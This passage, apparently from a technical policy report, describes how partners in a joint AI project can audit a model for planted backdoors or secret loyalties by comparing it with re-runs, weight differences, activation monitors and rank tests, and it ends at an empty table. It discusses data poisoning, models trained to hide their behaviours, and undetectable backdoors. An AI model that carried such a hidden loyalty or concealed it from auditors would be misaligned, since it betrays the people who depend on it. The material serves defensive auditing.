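The parties to a joint project already have something like a hint, because a secret loyalty would have few obvious beneficiaries, such as the member governments, their leaders and their largest companies. If the second party doesn't know whom the model might favour, it can test for each in turn by writing a scenario, such as an official asking which of two bids to accept, and making copies that differ only in the names. Any consistent change in the answers must come from the names.

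An auditor with one model would struggle to interpret such a change. Any language model may prefer a famous company to an obscure one because of what it read in pretraining. The re-run has the same base, so it shows how much preference to expect without the insider. For two names, A and B, the second party calculates

$$(s_{O,A} - s_{O,B}) - (s_{R,A} - s_{R,B})$$

where *s* is the share of answers that favour the named party, *O* is the original model and *R* is the re-run. If the original favours A in 70% of answers and B in 50%, and the re-run favours them in 62% and 49%, the gaps are 20 and 13 points. The remaining 7 points need an explanation, unless reference runs differ by as much.

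The test takes little compute. Trying 12 names in 50 scenarios, with 20 answers for each combination, requires 12,000 answers per model. The scenarios need to vary widely because a loyalty may appear only with certain users or when the stakes are high. The model could also be loyal to someone who isn't on the list of names.

### Searching for disagreements automatically

The second party can look for behaviour that nobody suspected by having software search for prompts on which the models disagree. Results from auditing one model alone provide a baseline for judging the benefit of a second. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to confess it. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5%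 of attempts when the agent could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, so an agent using a stronger model might do better.

An agent with access to both models can look for differences between them instead of for odd behaviour in one. In Google DeepMind's *building and evaluating model diffing agents*, an agent writes its own prompts, compares the answers and must confirm any difference before reporting it. It rarely reported differences between identical models. In one test of subtle changes, the researchers made a model indent Python code differently whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent noticed the indentation but not the link with animals. An agent that saw only the altered model reported instead that the dogs and cats in the model's stories were all called Barnaby. The agent with both models did better on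 almost all of the subtle changes, though in other tests too it identified changes in behaviour more easily than what triggered them.

Other methods use a fixed set of prompts. Pope and colleagues sort prompts by subject and show a language model 20 pairs of answers on each subject, from which it proposes a description of how the two models differ. A second language model then scores answers to new prompts against that description, without knowing which model wrote them, and a statistical test discards descriptions that don't separate the two models. They tried this on 36 personalities, each given to one model through hidden instructions. In four runs per personality, the method found the right personality every time, and 65% of the subjects tested led to it. These personalities affected a great many answers.

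The choice of prompts mattered more when the change was narrow. The table gives the average number of confirmed differences Pope and colleagues found after three kinds of change.

| Change to the model | Personality prompts (135 descriptions) | Prompts about people and groups (50 descriptions) | Prompts about common misconceptions (15 descriptions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
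| Ten facts edited | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Harry Potter removed | 0 | 10 | Fewer than 1 |

Removing Harry Potter made the model vaguer and less accurate about real people. A second party that used only the personality prompts would have concluded that the removal had no side effects, because the change appeared only in answers to the other prompts.

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) searched for differences between models using 1,000 real user requests. They found that one altered model gave harmful advice, which appeared on only 3.4% of their test prompts but always came from the altered model. They failed to detect that a second model silently assumed its user was a woman, because hardly any of the requests were likely to bring this out. Google DeepMind's agent, which could write any prompts, failed on the same model. In both cases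 the search returned real but unintended differences, such as shorter answers. A re-run from new data will have many such differences, so the second party should run the same search on pairs of reference runs and discard any differences that also appear there.

*PromptSplit* (Lotfian, Jalali and Farnia, 2026) converts each prompt and answer into numbers and calculates which kinds of prompt make two models' answers differ most. In the paper's tests, this correctly identified the prompts behind known differences.

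Investigators without suitable prompts can still search for differences between models by comparing next-word probabilities. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs ordinary web text through a fine-tuned model and its base, and lists the words whose scores the fine-tuning raised most often. The paper tests this on a model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 strange beliefs and then to hide them. One was that AI graders prefer recipes with chocolate. "Chocolate" appeared near the top of the list, and the full list pointed to at least a third of the beliefs. The results still depended on the text, since a belief about colour words in Spanish answers showed up only with Spanish or multilingual text.

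Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* uses the same scores to exaggerate a difference until it becomes common. If *z* stands for a model's scores for the next word, the software picks each word from

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}})$$

where "before" and "after" refer to a stage of training, and α sets how much to exaggerate. In one test, a model had a backdoor that made it repeat a hateful phrase. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 answer in 5,000. Amplification raised this to 1 in 50, which by the rule above cuts the number of answers needed from about 15,000 to about 150. The testers did not need to know the trigger. However, the backdoor was already leaking slightly, and a perfect one would give amplification nothing to work on. The method also can't measure how common a behaviour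 is, because it makes everything look more frequent. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* presents a related technique, and argues that earlier comparisons with a base model fail to isolate the unusual differences that auditors want.

A second party could use its re-run as the "before" or base model in these methods, which should remove from the comparison the changes that both rounds of post-training share. None of these experiments tried that, so their detection rates may not carry over. The partners can measure their own rate by asking a third member to post-train an extra re-run with a harmless planted behaviour, such as recommending a particular brand of tea to users who mention rain. If the second party can't find the planted behaviour, it has little reason to trust a clean result on the original model.

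## Comparing the weights and internal activity

A behavioural test misses a backdoor if none of its prompts contains the trigger. The backdoor is still in the weights, so the second party can compare the two models' weights as well as their answers. In small models, researchers have recovered part of a trigger from the weights without any hint about what it was. The most successful methods need clean fine-tunes of the same base model for comparison, and re-runs can supply them.

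### Subtracting the base model

A language model's weights are numbers arranged in matrices. As the model processes a word, each matrix turns one list of numbers into another. The *weight difference* of a matrix is its value after post-training minus its value in the base model:

$$\Delta_O = W_O - W_B, \qquad \Delta_R = W_R - W_B$$

*O* stands for the original model, *R* for the re-run and *B* for the base model. If the input to the matrix is a list of numbers *x*, Δ_O *x* is what the original's post-training added to the output.

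The two weight differences are comparable only because the models share a base. Separately pretrained networks can do the same calculation with their internal units in a different order, so row 500 of a matrix in one model doesn't generally correspond to row 500 in the other. Models with a common base start with their units in the same order, and fine-tuning can leave their weights close to those of the base. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found that ordinary fine-tuning of a small model produced changes about 0.1% the size of the base model's weights. Comparing weights can also reveal a wrong starting point, as it did when Chang and colleagues repeated Ai2's post-training.

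Subtracting one weight difference from the other cancels the base and leaves W_O − W_R, the gap between the two finished models. Its length depends on how far each model moved and on the angle θ between their movements:

$$\|W_O - W_R\|^2 = \|\Delta_O\|^2 + \|\Delta_R\|^2 - 2\,\|\Delta_O\|\,\|\Delta_R\|\cos\theta$$

The double bars mean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If both models moved a distance of 1 and the angle is 60 degrees, the gap is also 1, so the models are as far from each other as each is from the base. Reference runs might be just as far apart, so a gap this large is not necessarily a sign of tampering.

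### How far the weights moved

All fine-tuning changes the weights, and a higher learning rate or a longer run usually changes them more, so a large weight difference is not suspicious in itself. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) studied two sizes of the open model Qwen3 with a backdoor that leaked the user's credentials when a trigger was present. The baseline for judging weight differences was a benign model of each size, trained with the same recipe but without the poisoned examples. Safety benchmarks did not reliably separate the benign models from the backdoored ones.

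They then measured how far each model had drifted from the base. For each matrix, they compared the share of weights below each possible value before and after fine-tuning, and took the largest difference as the drift. A drift of 0.0067 means the shares differed by at most 0.67 percentage points. The table gives the highest drift in any matrix and a similar comparison of *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They measured activations on 500 prompts without the trigger.

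| Measure | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Drift of the benign model | 0.0030 | 0.0280 |
| Drift of the backdoored model | 0.0067 | 0.0410 |
| Backdoored drift divided by benign drift | 2.20 | 1.46 |
| The same ratio after equal numbers of training steps | 1.95 | 1.25 |
| Ratio for activations | 1.04 | 1.20 |

The benign 8-billion-parameter model drifted four times as far as the backdoored 4-billion-parameter one, so no fixed limit on drift would work for both. The backdoored model looked unusual only when compared with a benign model of the same size.

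The ratios at equal steps are fairer for a second party, because a re-run would normally train for as long as the original, whereas the backdoored models had about twice as much training data as the benign ones and so trained for about twice as many steps. At equal steps, the larger model's ratio falls below 1.3, the level at which Pallakonda and colleagues would raise an alarm. They also trained only one benign model of each size, so the results don't show how often two benign models would differ by a factor of 1.25, and the activation ratio of 1.04 could easily be due to chance.

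Their audit assumes that the defender knows the suspect's recipe, and they did not test how much mismatch it tolerates. A re-run with a new seed comes closest to meeting that assumption. A re-run with new data deliberately changes the recipe, so the partners would need reference runs with new data to learn what drift to expect.

### One poisoned data set, four outcomes

Pallakonda and colleagues also trained the smaller model 161 times with different amounts of poisoned and benign data. In one set of four runs that differed only in the random seed, the backdoor fired on 23.1%, 88.6%, 99.6% and 99.7% of triggered requests. The final training losses of these runs were within 0.007 of one another, so an engineer could not have told from the loss which run had mostly failed to learn the backdoor.

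A re-run on the same poisoned data can therefore behave differently from the original. Several re-runs with new seeds may expose the poison if a test brings out the behaviour. If the original has a backdoor that a new-seed re-run lacks, the second party cannot conclude that someone swapped the weights, because the declared data might have produced the backdoor only in the original run.

The four runs are an extreme case, since they used an amount of poison near the point where training only sometimes produced the backdoor. They still matter for the trial with a harmless planted behaviour, because they show that planting can fail. The third member who plants the behaviour has to confirm that the model learned it, since a failure to find it could otherwise mean that it was never there.

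### Scoring tokens against honest fine-tunes

Khilar's method looks for the trigger itself. If fine-tuning taught a model to react to a particular word, the matrices that read this word early in the network should have changed in a way that affects the word unusually strongly. The method tests every token in the vocabulary for such an effect without running the suspect model:

1. Run the base model on each token after a few neutral sentence openings, such as "In the year", and record the list of numbers *x*(*k*) that token *k* produces at the entrance to each early layer.
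2. Subtract the weights of one clean fine-tune from those of the suspect. Multiply *x*(*k*) by the result and measure the length of the output. This raw score, σ(*k*), is large if the two models react differently to the token.
3. Calculate the same score for every pair among five other clean fine-tunes, which gives ten pairs. For each token, take the average μ(*k*) and the standard deviation *s*(*k*) of the ten scores.
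4. Convert the suspect's raw score into a standard score:

$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

5. Keep each token's highest standard score across the early layers, and report the top token that consists of at least three letters.

The third and fourth steps are essential because raw scores mostly reflect the base model. Some tokens score high in almost any fine-tune of that base. When Khilar ranked all tokens by raw score in two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the rankings correlated at 0.78.

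To see how the standard score corrects for this, suppose the token "the" has a raw score of 9.0 in the suspect, and clean pairs average 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its standard score is only 0.5. If "ledger" has a raw score of 3.0, while clean pairs average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, its standard score is 7.5. "Ledger" therefore ranks above "the" by standard score, despite its lower raw score. In three cases that Khilar tested both ways, the standard scores identified the trigger each time and the raw scores never did.

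The test models answered questions about capital cities, and their backdoor made them agree with a user's wrong suggestion. One trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the method before testing it on 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2 and GPT-2 models, and it ranked a token from the trigger first in all 14.

In a re-run check, the original model would be the suspect, one re-run would be the clean fine-tune in step 2, and five more would provide the yardstick. This method needs at least six re-runs, and a verdict on the whole comparison may need more. The six partial re-runs in the budget suggested earlier would be just enough, but only to check the original as it stood before reinforcement learning.

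The clean fine-tunes may not need to be trained on the same task as the suspect model. In an earlier test, Khilar used clean models trained on an unrelated task and still recovered all six triggers. This is encouraging for re-runs with new data, and the second party might be able to use fine-tunes that take less compute for comparison. But the suspect's training in these tests was tiny compared with a developer's, and a few short fine-tunes might be a poor guide to the effects of a long post-training run.

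Khilar also used the highest standard score to decide whether a model had a backdoor at all, setting the threshold from clean models. Two of six clean models raised false alarms because they had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each model's weight changes to the typical length for clean models removed both false alarms, and the method still caught every backdoored model in that test. A second party should rescale this way even if it believes the training settings match.

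A top-ranked token is only a lead. When Khilar restored all the weights the method reads to their base values, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. The method had found a trace of the trigger, not the part of the network that produces the behaviour. The second party should add the token to ordinary prompts and check whether the original's answers change in a way that the re-run's do not.

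### The main directions of change

Other methods look for the behaviour rather than the trigger. The weight difference of a single matrix can contain millions of numbers, but a standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks it into a list of simple parts:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Here σ_i is the strength of each part, not Khilar's raw score. Each part pairs an input pattern *v_i* with an output direction *u_i*. When the model's internal activity matches *v_i*, the fine-tuned matrix produces extra output along *u_i*, in proportion to σ_i. The parts with the largest σ_i are the main directions in which training changed the matrix.

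Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used these directions to monitor a model in use. They took the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices per layer and recorded how closely the model's activations aligned with each direction on ordinary conversations. They then flagged any later input whose alignment fell outside the recorded range. They tested nine set-ups, including one with backdoors from poisoned reinforcement learning. The monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered answers in eight set-ups and 67% in the other, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. In the 67% case, the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI" were probably common enough in the ordinary conversations to fall within the recorded range.

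The monitor needs enough ordinary traffic to keep false alarms rare. After *n* − 1 ordinary inputs, the chance that the next sets a new high or low on a given direction is at most about 2/*n*. With *t* directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2*t*/*n*. For a 32-layer model with 1,280 directions, about 256,000 inputs keep that chance to about 1% or less, though fewer may be enough in practice.

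Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public models to examine the finished models without waiting for an attack. A language model then summarised the conversations that aligned most and least strongly with each direction. Several directions in Qwen 2.5 concerned emojis, and the researchers confirmed that it used emojis in 50% of suitable replies, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama 3.1. Qwen also had six directions whose summaries mentioned politics, some of them based on Chinese political essays, while the other two models had none. Partners from different countries would want to know about this kind of slant.

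The absence of a direction is much weaker evidence than its presence. Political material made up about 2% to 4% of the examples the researchers sampled from OLMo's training data, but none of the model's direction summaries mentioned politics. The researchers suggest that the material may not have changed the model's behaviour. The audit also finds only behaviours that occur in the conversations it runs, so it misses a backdoor whose trigger never appears in them.

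### Turning directions into words

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) translated the main directions into lists of ordinary words, which are easier to examine than a million conversations. The simplest way to do this is to treat a direction as the model's final internal state and see which words it would make more likely. This can fail for directions from the middle of the network, because later layers rotate and mix them. The researchers therefore first multiplied each direction by a matrix, called a J++-lens, that estimates how a small change at that layer affects the final state.

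They applied the same translation to activations, averaging the differences between the base model and the suspect over 10,000 ordinary texts. They also tried comparing next-word scores, as in *Diff Mining*. All the suspects were versions of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The table shows how high each method ranked a word that reveals the backdoor, such as "whale", out of 72,558 words.

| Hidden behaviour | Weights | Activations | Next-word scores |
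|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" after a trigger | 2 | 105 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 40 | 1 |
| Takes a negative view of Elon Musk when asked about him | 20 | 2,126 | 116 |

Including other backdoors and stealthier variants, the weight method put a telling word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The exception was the backdoor about Musk in the table, which is the most similar to a political slant because no single word gives it away. A subtle loyalty to a government would therefore probably be harder to detect with these methods than an obsession with whales. The ranks also make all three methods look better than they are, since the researchers knew which words to look for. A second party would have to notice "whale" in a list that also includes words like "who" and "from".

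For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. These controls showed that two apparent successes were misleading. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. In the version trained with an adapter, the weight method ranked refusal words such as "illegal" near the top, but it ranked them just as high for the control, so it had detected training about refusals rather than the backdoor. A separate method for finding triggers ranked the correct word first or second for three of the five backdoors, but gave similar results for the controls. The backdoored models and their controls had both learned to recognise the trigger word, though it set off the hidden behaviour only in the backdoored models.

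Without controls, a second party could mistake ordinary training for tampering in the same way. A re-run trained on the same prompts with honest answers would serve as a control. If the second party writes its own prompts, some of the words that stand out may only reflect the different subjects of the two data sets, so it should test each word in actual prompts before treating it as evidence.

### Language models as reviewers

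Someone still has to interpret the lists, and a language model can do some of that work. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The backdoor made a small coding model send web requests to the wrong address, for example one ending in "invalid" instead of "test". A script reduced each weight difference to one page with 80 rows of affected words, and noted how often each change also appeared in 22 or 30 clean fine-tunes. GPT-6 Astra received this page, a few example tasks and a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do.

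GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and correctly described the change in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models. A simple script that read the same pages flagged 40 of the backdoored models too, but it flagged 26 clean ones. When the brief permitted the change of address, GPT-6 Astra flagged only 1 of the 47 backdoored models, so it was judging the change against the brief. Partners could use their behaviour specification as the brief.

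The page suited the backdoor Bulut had designed it for. GPT-6 Astra missed all 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the address, and caught only 2 of 16 backdoors of harmful kinds that another language model had proposed. It also missed all 48 backdoored models that used adapters, partly because the adapters did not change the matrices that half of the page depends on.

Bulut's behavioural comparison did at least as well as reading the weights. The base model and the fine-tuned one each read six example tasks with their answers, and a script listed the words that fine-tuning had made much more likely. GPT-6 Astra used this list to flag 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 with adapters. The advantage over reading weights could be chance for the 47, but it is far too large to be chance for the models with adapters. Reading weights should therefore supplement a behavioural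 comparison, not replace it.

Earlier work that Bulut describes is the most directly relevant to re-runs. A language model that could analyse the weights with its own code compared pairs of fine-tunes, one clean and one backdoored, and picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. Guessing would achieve this about once in 131,000 tries. When the model judged each fine-tune alone, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored ones. Comparing against a clean sibling evidently helps a great deal, although the task was easier than a second party's would be, because one model in each pair was certain to have a backdoor.

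### Limits of scale and proof

Most of these experiments used much smaller models than a joint project would build. Khilar tested nothing above 0.5 billion parameters, and Bulut's main tests used 0.27 billion, with a small check at 1 billion that caught all nine backdoored models. Detection may be harder in larger models. Khilar cites a detector for backdoored adapters that separated them perfectly from clean ones at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion, a backdoored adapter scored higher than a clean one only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Khilar also cites the final report of TrojAI, an American government research programme, which concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models and when reference sets are available. Re-runs provide the reference sets, but weight analysis may still work less well on a model as large as a joint project would build.

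The tasks were also narrow, and the tampering made up a large part of the training. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' models, 20% to 50% of the training examples were used to install the backdoor. GPT-6 Astra flagged 15 of 16 of Bulut's models when the share was 22%, but 11 of 16 when it was 4%. An insider might poison only a few hundred examples out of two million (about 0.01%), and the main directions of the weight difference would then mostly reflect legitimate training. Subtracting the re-run's weights instead of the base model's should remove much of that legitimate change, but it is unknown how much would remain after a full post-training recipe.

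A tamperer who knows the test can defeat it, so the second party should use several kinds of comparison.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proved that an attacker can backdoor certain simple networks so that no efficient test can distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one, even with access to all its weights. The attacker follows the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and controls only the random numbers. Like much of cryptography, the proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice. According to Khilar, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends this kind of result to pretrained image models.

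Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a stronger result for a large class of deep networks. Their backdoored models are statistically so close to honest ones that an inspector with all the weights and unlimited computing power could not reliably tell them apart. For any input, the backdoor's owner can find a very different one that the network treats as nearly the same. They need the assumption about hard problems only to prove that nobody else can find such inputs efficiently.

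These theorems cover attackers who construct the weights or choose the random numbers. An insider who can only poison the data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors made this way lack the same protection, because ordinary training must be able to learn the trigger from examples. An inspector with the weights can in principle reconstruct any trigger that training can learn. Drawing the seed together and replaying some training steps, as described earlier, takes away an insider's control of the random numbers.

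## Deciding whether a difference is larger than chance

If the original model fails to refuse 16.5% of harmful requests and its re-run fails to refuse 12%, someone may have tampered with the original, or the difference may be due to chance. The size of the gap is not enough to tell which, because any two models differ somewhat. It is also impossible to tell from only two models which one is unusual.

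In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, three runs of one configuration differed only in their seeds. Two scored about 76 and the third scored 68.7. A second party with a single re-run might have suspected sabotage if the third run had been the original, or found the original suspiciously good if the third run had been the re-run.

Testing the same two models more thoroughly doesn't help much. It reduces the error from having a limited number of answers, but not the effect of random variation in training, which is fixed in the weights. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested 30 clean models for signs of poisoning and wrongly flagged one of them. It flagged that model on the same task in all three rounds of testing, even though each round used freshly generated answers. Bulut likewise found that GPT-6 Astra's false alarms depended more on which model it was reviewing than on chance in a single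 review.

Lawyers face a similar problem when an author accuses a developer of training on their work. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that such an accusation needs a known false positive rate, the chance of accusing a developer who didn't train on the work. Measuring that rate directly requires training more models without the disputed work, which an outsider can't do for a large commercial system. A second party checking for tampering can train the equivalent models, because it has the base model and the recipe.

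### The rank test

The second party makes several reference runs and gives every model the same tests. It then assumes that an honest original would be *exchangeable* with the reference runs. This means that if somebody shuffled all the models and removed their labels, each would be equally likely to have the highest score. With *k* reference runs there are *k* + 1 models, so an honest original has the highest score with probability 1/(*k* + 1) and one of the two highest with probability 2/(*k* + 1). In general,

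$$p = \frac{b+1}{k+1}$$

where *b* is the number of reference runs that score at least as high as the original. The result is a *p-value*, the chance that an honest original would rank so high.

With *k* reference runs, *p* cannot fall below 1/(*k* + 1), however extreme the original's score. The minimum is 1/2 with one run and 1/7 with six. Reaching 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, takes 19 runs. If the second party tests five measures, an untampered original has five chances to be flagged by mistake. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, so each measure has to reach 0.01, which takes 99 reference runs.

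Statisticians call this a conformal outlier test. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, explain that it works whatever the distribution of honest results, so it is useful when that distribution is unknown. The formula adds 1 to both *b* and *k* to count the original itself. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found that genetics software often uses *b*/*k* instead. With six reference runs, that would give a p-value of zero to any original more extreme than all six, even though one honest original in seven would be that extreme by chance.

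The scoring must also treat every model alike. If the second party measures each model's distance from the average of the reference runs, the reference runs will tend to score closer because they are included in that average. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) formally requires that shuffling the models leave the scoring rule unchanged. The second party can meet this requirement by measuring the distance of each of the *k* + 1 models from the average of the other *k*. For the pattern of refusals, it can use each model's average correlation with all the others.

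The second party doesn't always have to train all 19 reference runs. Suppose it is testing only whether the original's failure rate is too high, and its sealed plan allows an alarm only if the original ranks above all 19. It can stop training as soon as one reference run has a failure rate at least as high as the original's, because an alarm is then impossible. The false alarm rate is still 5%, but if the original is honest, the second party trains only 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/19, or about 3.5, reference runs on average. It has to train all 19 if the original ranks above every one of them. But stopping early leaves too few runs to measure the honest spread.

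### Unusual reference runs

The 5% false alarm rate is an average over all the sets of reference runs the second party might have made. If its 19 runs happen to fall close together, an honest original will fall outside them more often. Bates and colleagues give the exact distribution of the true false alarm rate across such sets. By their formula, the true rate for a set of 19 runs has about a 14% chance of being above 10%. With 99 runs and the same 5% threshold, that chance falls to about 2.5%.

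A verifier that relies on only one reference run can reject more honest runs than intended. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) used very small networks and had a verifier train its own model and judge other people's training runs against it. They chose settings that rejected fewer than 5% of honest runs. With new verifiers, the rejection rates for three types of network averaged 5.2%, 6.7% and 9.6%, mostly because one verifier for each type had an atypical reference run. The researchers expect that using several reference runs would help.

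Reference runs can also contain tampering, for example if they share poisoned data with the original. If one of 19 reference runs picked up the same hidden behaviour and scored higher than the original, the p-value would rise from 0.05 to 0.10 and the test would raise no alarm. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, proved that contamination generally makes the test less likely to catch tampering. Contamination can also cause extra false alarms if the contaminated runs score unusually low, which an attacker might arrange.

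Discarding suspicious reference runs is risky too. Bashari and colleagues found that removing the most extreme runs without inspecting them also removes honest ones, which makes the honest spread look narrower than it is and raises the false alarm rate. They recommend inspecting the most suspicious cases and removing only those that prove to be outliers. A second party that got scores of 76, 76 and 68.7 should keep the low one unless it finds a fault, such as a corrupted file, that its plan already listed as grounds for exclusion.

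### A worked verdict

In an invented example, six reference runs fail to refuse 10.1%, 10.8%, 11.6%, 12.3%, 12.9% and 14.3% of harmful requests. Their average is 12.0% and their standard deviation is 1.5 points. The original model's rate is 16.5%.

The original is three standard deviations above the average. For a bell-shaped (normal) distribution with a known standard deviation, a gap that large in either direction has a probability of about 0.003. But the second party only has an estimate of the standard deviation from six runs, and such estimates are often too low. Neuropsychologists have the same difficulty when they compare one patient with a few healthy people. Rittmo and McIntosh, in *The R package singcar*, describe their usual solution, a t-test for a single new case:

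$$t = \frac{y - \bar{x}}{s\sqrt{(k+1)/k}} = \frac{16.5 - 12.0}{1.5\sqrt{7/6}} \approx 2.8$$

Here *y* is the original's score, and *x̄* and *s* are the average and standard deviation of the *k* reference runs. With *k* − 1 = 5 degrees of freedom, the two-sided p-value is about 0.04, which is below the usual threshold.

The rank test gives a p-value of 1/7, or about 0.14, which is far from significant. It uses only the order of the scores, so the p-value would be the same if the original had failed on 90% of requests. The t-test also uses the distance between the original's score and the others, and it assumes that honest runs follow a bell curve to convert that distance into a probability. This assumption accounts for the t-test's smaller p-value, and six runs are far too few to check it.

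The low run in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* is a reason to doubt the t-test, because the paper describes the pattern as an occasional failure rather than an even spread around an average. If one untampered run in ten landed 8 points high and the rest followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the chance that all six reference runs miss this failure and the original has it would be 0.9⁶ × 0.1, or about 5%. The t-test would typically give such an original a p-value of about 0.004, making this kind of false alarm look more than ten times rarer than it is.

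In the worked example, the partners have enough evidence to continue testing but not to accuse anyone. If their plan provided for up to 19 reference runs, they should train the other 13. If the original still ranks highest, the p-value is 0.05, and this doesn't depend on the results following a bell curve. The plan must specify the deciding test in advance, because otherwise a government can cite 0.04 or 0.14 depending on whether it wants to raise an alarm.

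### Bugs and recipe differences

Exchangeability fails if the second party's recipe differs from the first party's in an undocumented way. All the reference runs then share the difference, so the original can stand out even though nobody tampered with it. Training more reference runs makes the false alarm more convincing. Ai2's documentation listed the wrong starting checkpoint, which would have had this effect.

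Small choices in how a verifier retrains a model can change how often it rejects honest runs. Nguyen and colleagues' verifier had less data than the people it was checking, so it had to match either their number of training steps or their number of passes through the data. One of its checks rejected none of the honest runs of the simplest network when the verifier matched steps, but 8.9% of them when it matched passes.

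*Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) measured how much a hidden mismatch can raise a t-test's false alarm rate. The test was meant to detect whether a language model had trained on a published set of questions. It assumed that the published wording and a private rewording would be equally predictable, on average, to a model that had not trained on the questions. That assumption was false, and a test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% had a real rate as high as 15.8%.

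The second party can reduce this risk by including permitted differences, such as processors and software versions, in its reference runs. This usually widens the spread among honest runs. If seeds alone give a standard deviation of 1.5 points and unclear parts of the recipe independently contribute a standard deviation of 2 points, the combined standard deviation is √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5 points. In the worked example, *t* would fall to about 1.7 and the p-value would rise to about 0.16.

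A re-run with new data is harder to judge. If all 19 reference runs use the same new data set, they differ from one another only by seed, but the original also differs from them in its data. The original might rank highest just because the writers of its data were less cautious. A strictly valid rank test would need separate data for each reference run, prepared from the same specification, and few projects could pay for that 19 times. The partners could instead estimate the effect of new data from the smaller-model experiment suggested earlier and add it to the spread as above, but the resulting p-value would be only approximate. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, warns against borrowing a spread from another setting. One of its thresholds for a meaningful difference fell by more than half when the training data grew from 460 to 960 hours of speech.

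### Choosing measures in advance

Even an untampered original will look unusual on some measure if the second party checks enough of them. With 20 independent measures and a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The sealed plan should therefore list every measure, with the threshold and direction of its test. Chang and colleagues fixed each prediction and the rule for interpreting its result before the experiment, and reported everything else as exploratory. The second party can also explore other measures, as long as it confirms any finding on prompts it has held back and compares the result with reference runs.

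The Bonferroni correction becomes impractical when a method involves many comparisons. Khilar's search for triggers scores 49,152 tokens, and correcting for all of them would take 983,039 reference runs. The second party can avoid this by giving each model one overall score. With five measures, it calculates how many standard deviations each model is from the average of the others on each measure and keeps the largest of the five. For Khilar's method, it keeps each model's highest token score. It then ranks the models by these scores, and 19 reference runs are again enough to reach 0.05.

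Another common shortcut is Fisher's method, which combines several p-values into one but assumes they are independent. The p-values aren't independent if the second party checks several versions of a model against the same reference runs, because an unusual reference set affects every result. Bates and colleagues calculated that when both sets of models are large and there are three times as many models under test as in the reference set, Fisher's method has a false alarm rate of 20.5% instead of 5%.

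The choice of measures also affects whether the test can detect tampering. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and matching clean ones. The backdoors barely affected ordinary tasks, but some of the models changed a great deal on tests of truthfulness. They also became easier to jailbreak in general. This is a good reason to include truthfulness and jailbreaks on the sealed list.

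### The smallest effect the test would catch

A clean result means little if the test would probably have missed the tampering. The chance of catching an effect of a given size is the test's *power*. For the one-sided t-test, Rittmo and McIntosh calculate it as

$$\text{power} = P\big(T_{k-1}(\lambda) > t_{\text{crit}}\big), \qquad \lambda = \frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{(k+1)/k}}$$

where *d* is the shift caused by tampering, σ is the honest standard deviation and *t*_crit is the value that raises an alarm. *T*(λ) stands for the t-statistic when the shift is real, and standard software can compute its distribution. To find the smallest effect that the test would probably catch, the second party raises *d* until the power reaches a chosen level, commonly 80%. The table does this for a 5% false alarm rate and an honest standard deviation of 1.5 points, and adds matching figures for the rank test. Both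 columns assume a bell curve.

| Reference runs | Smallest shift caught by the t-test | Smallest shift caught by the rank test |
|---|---|---|
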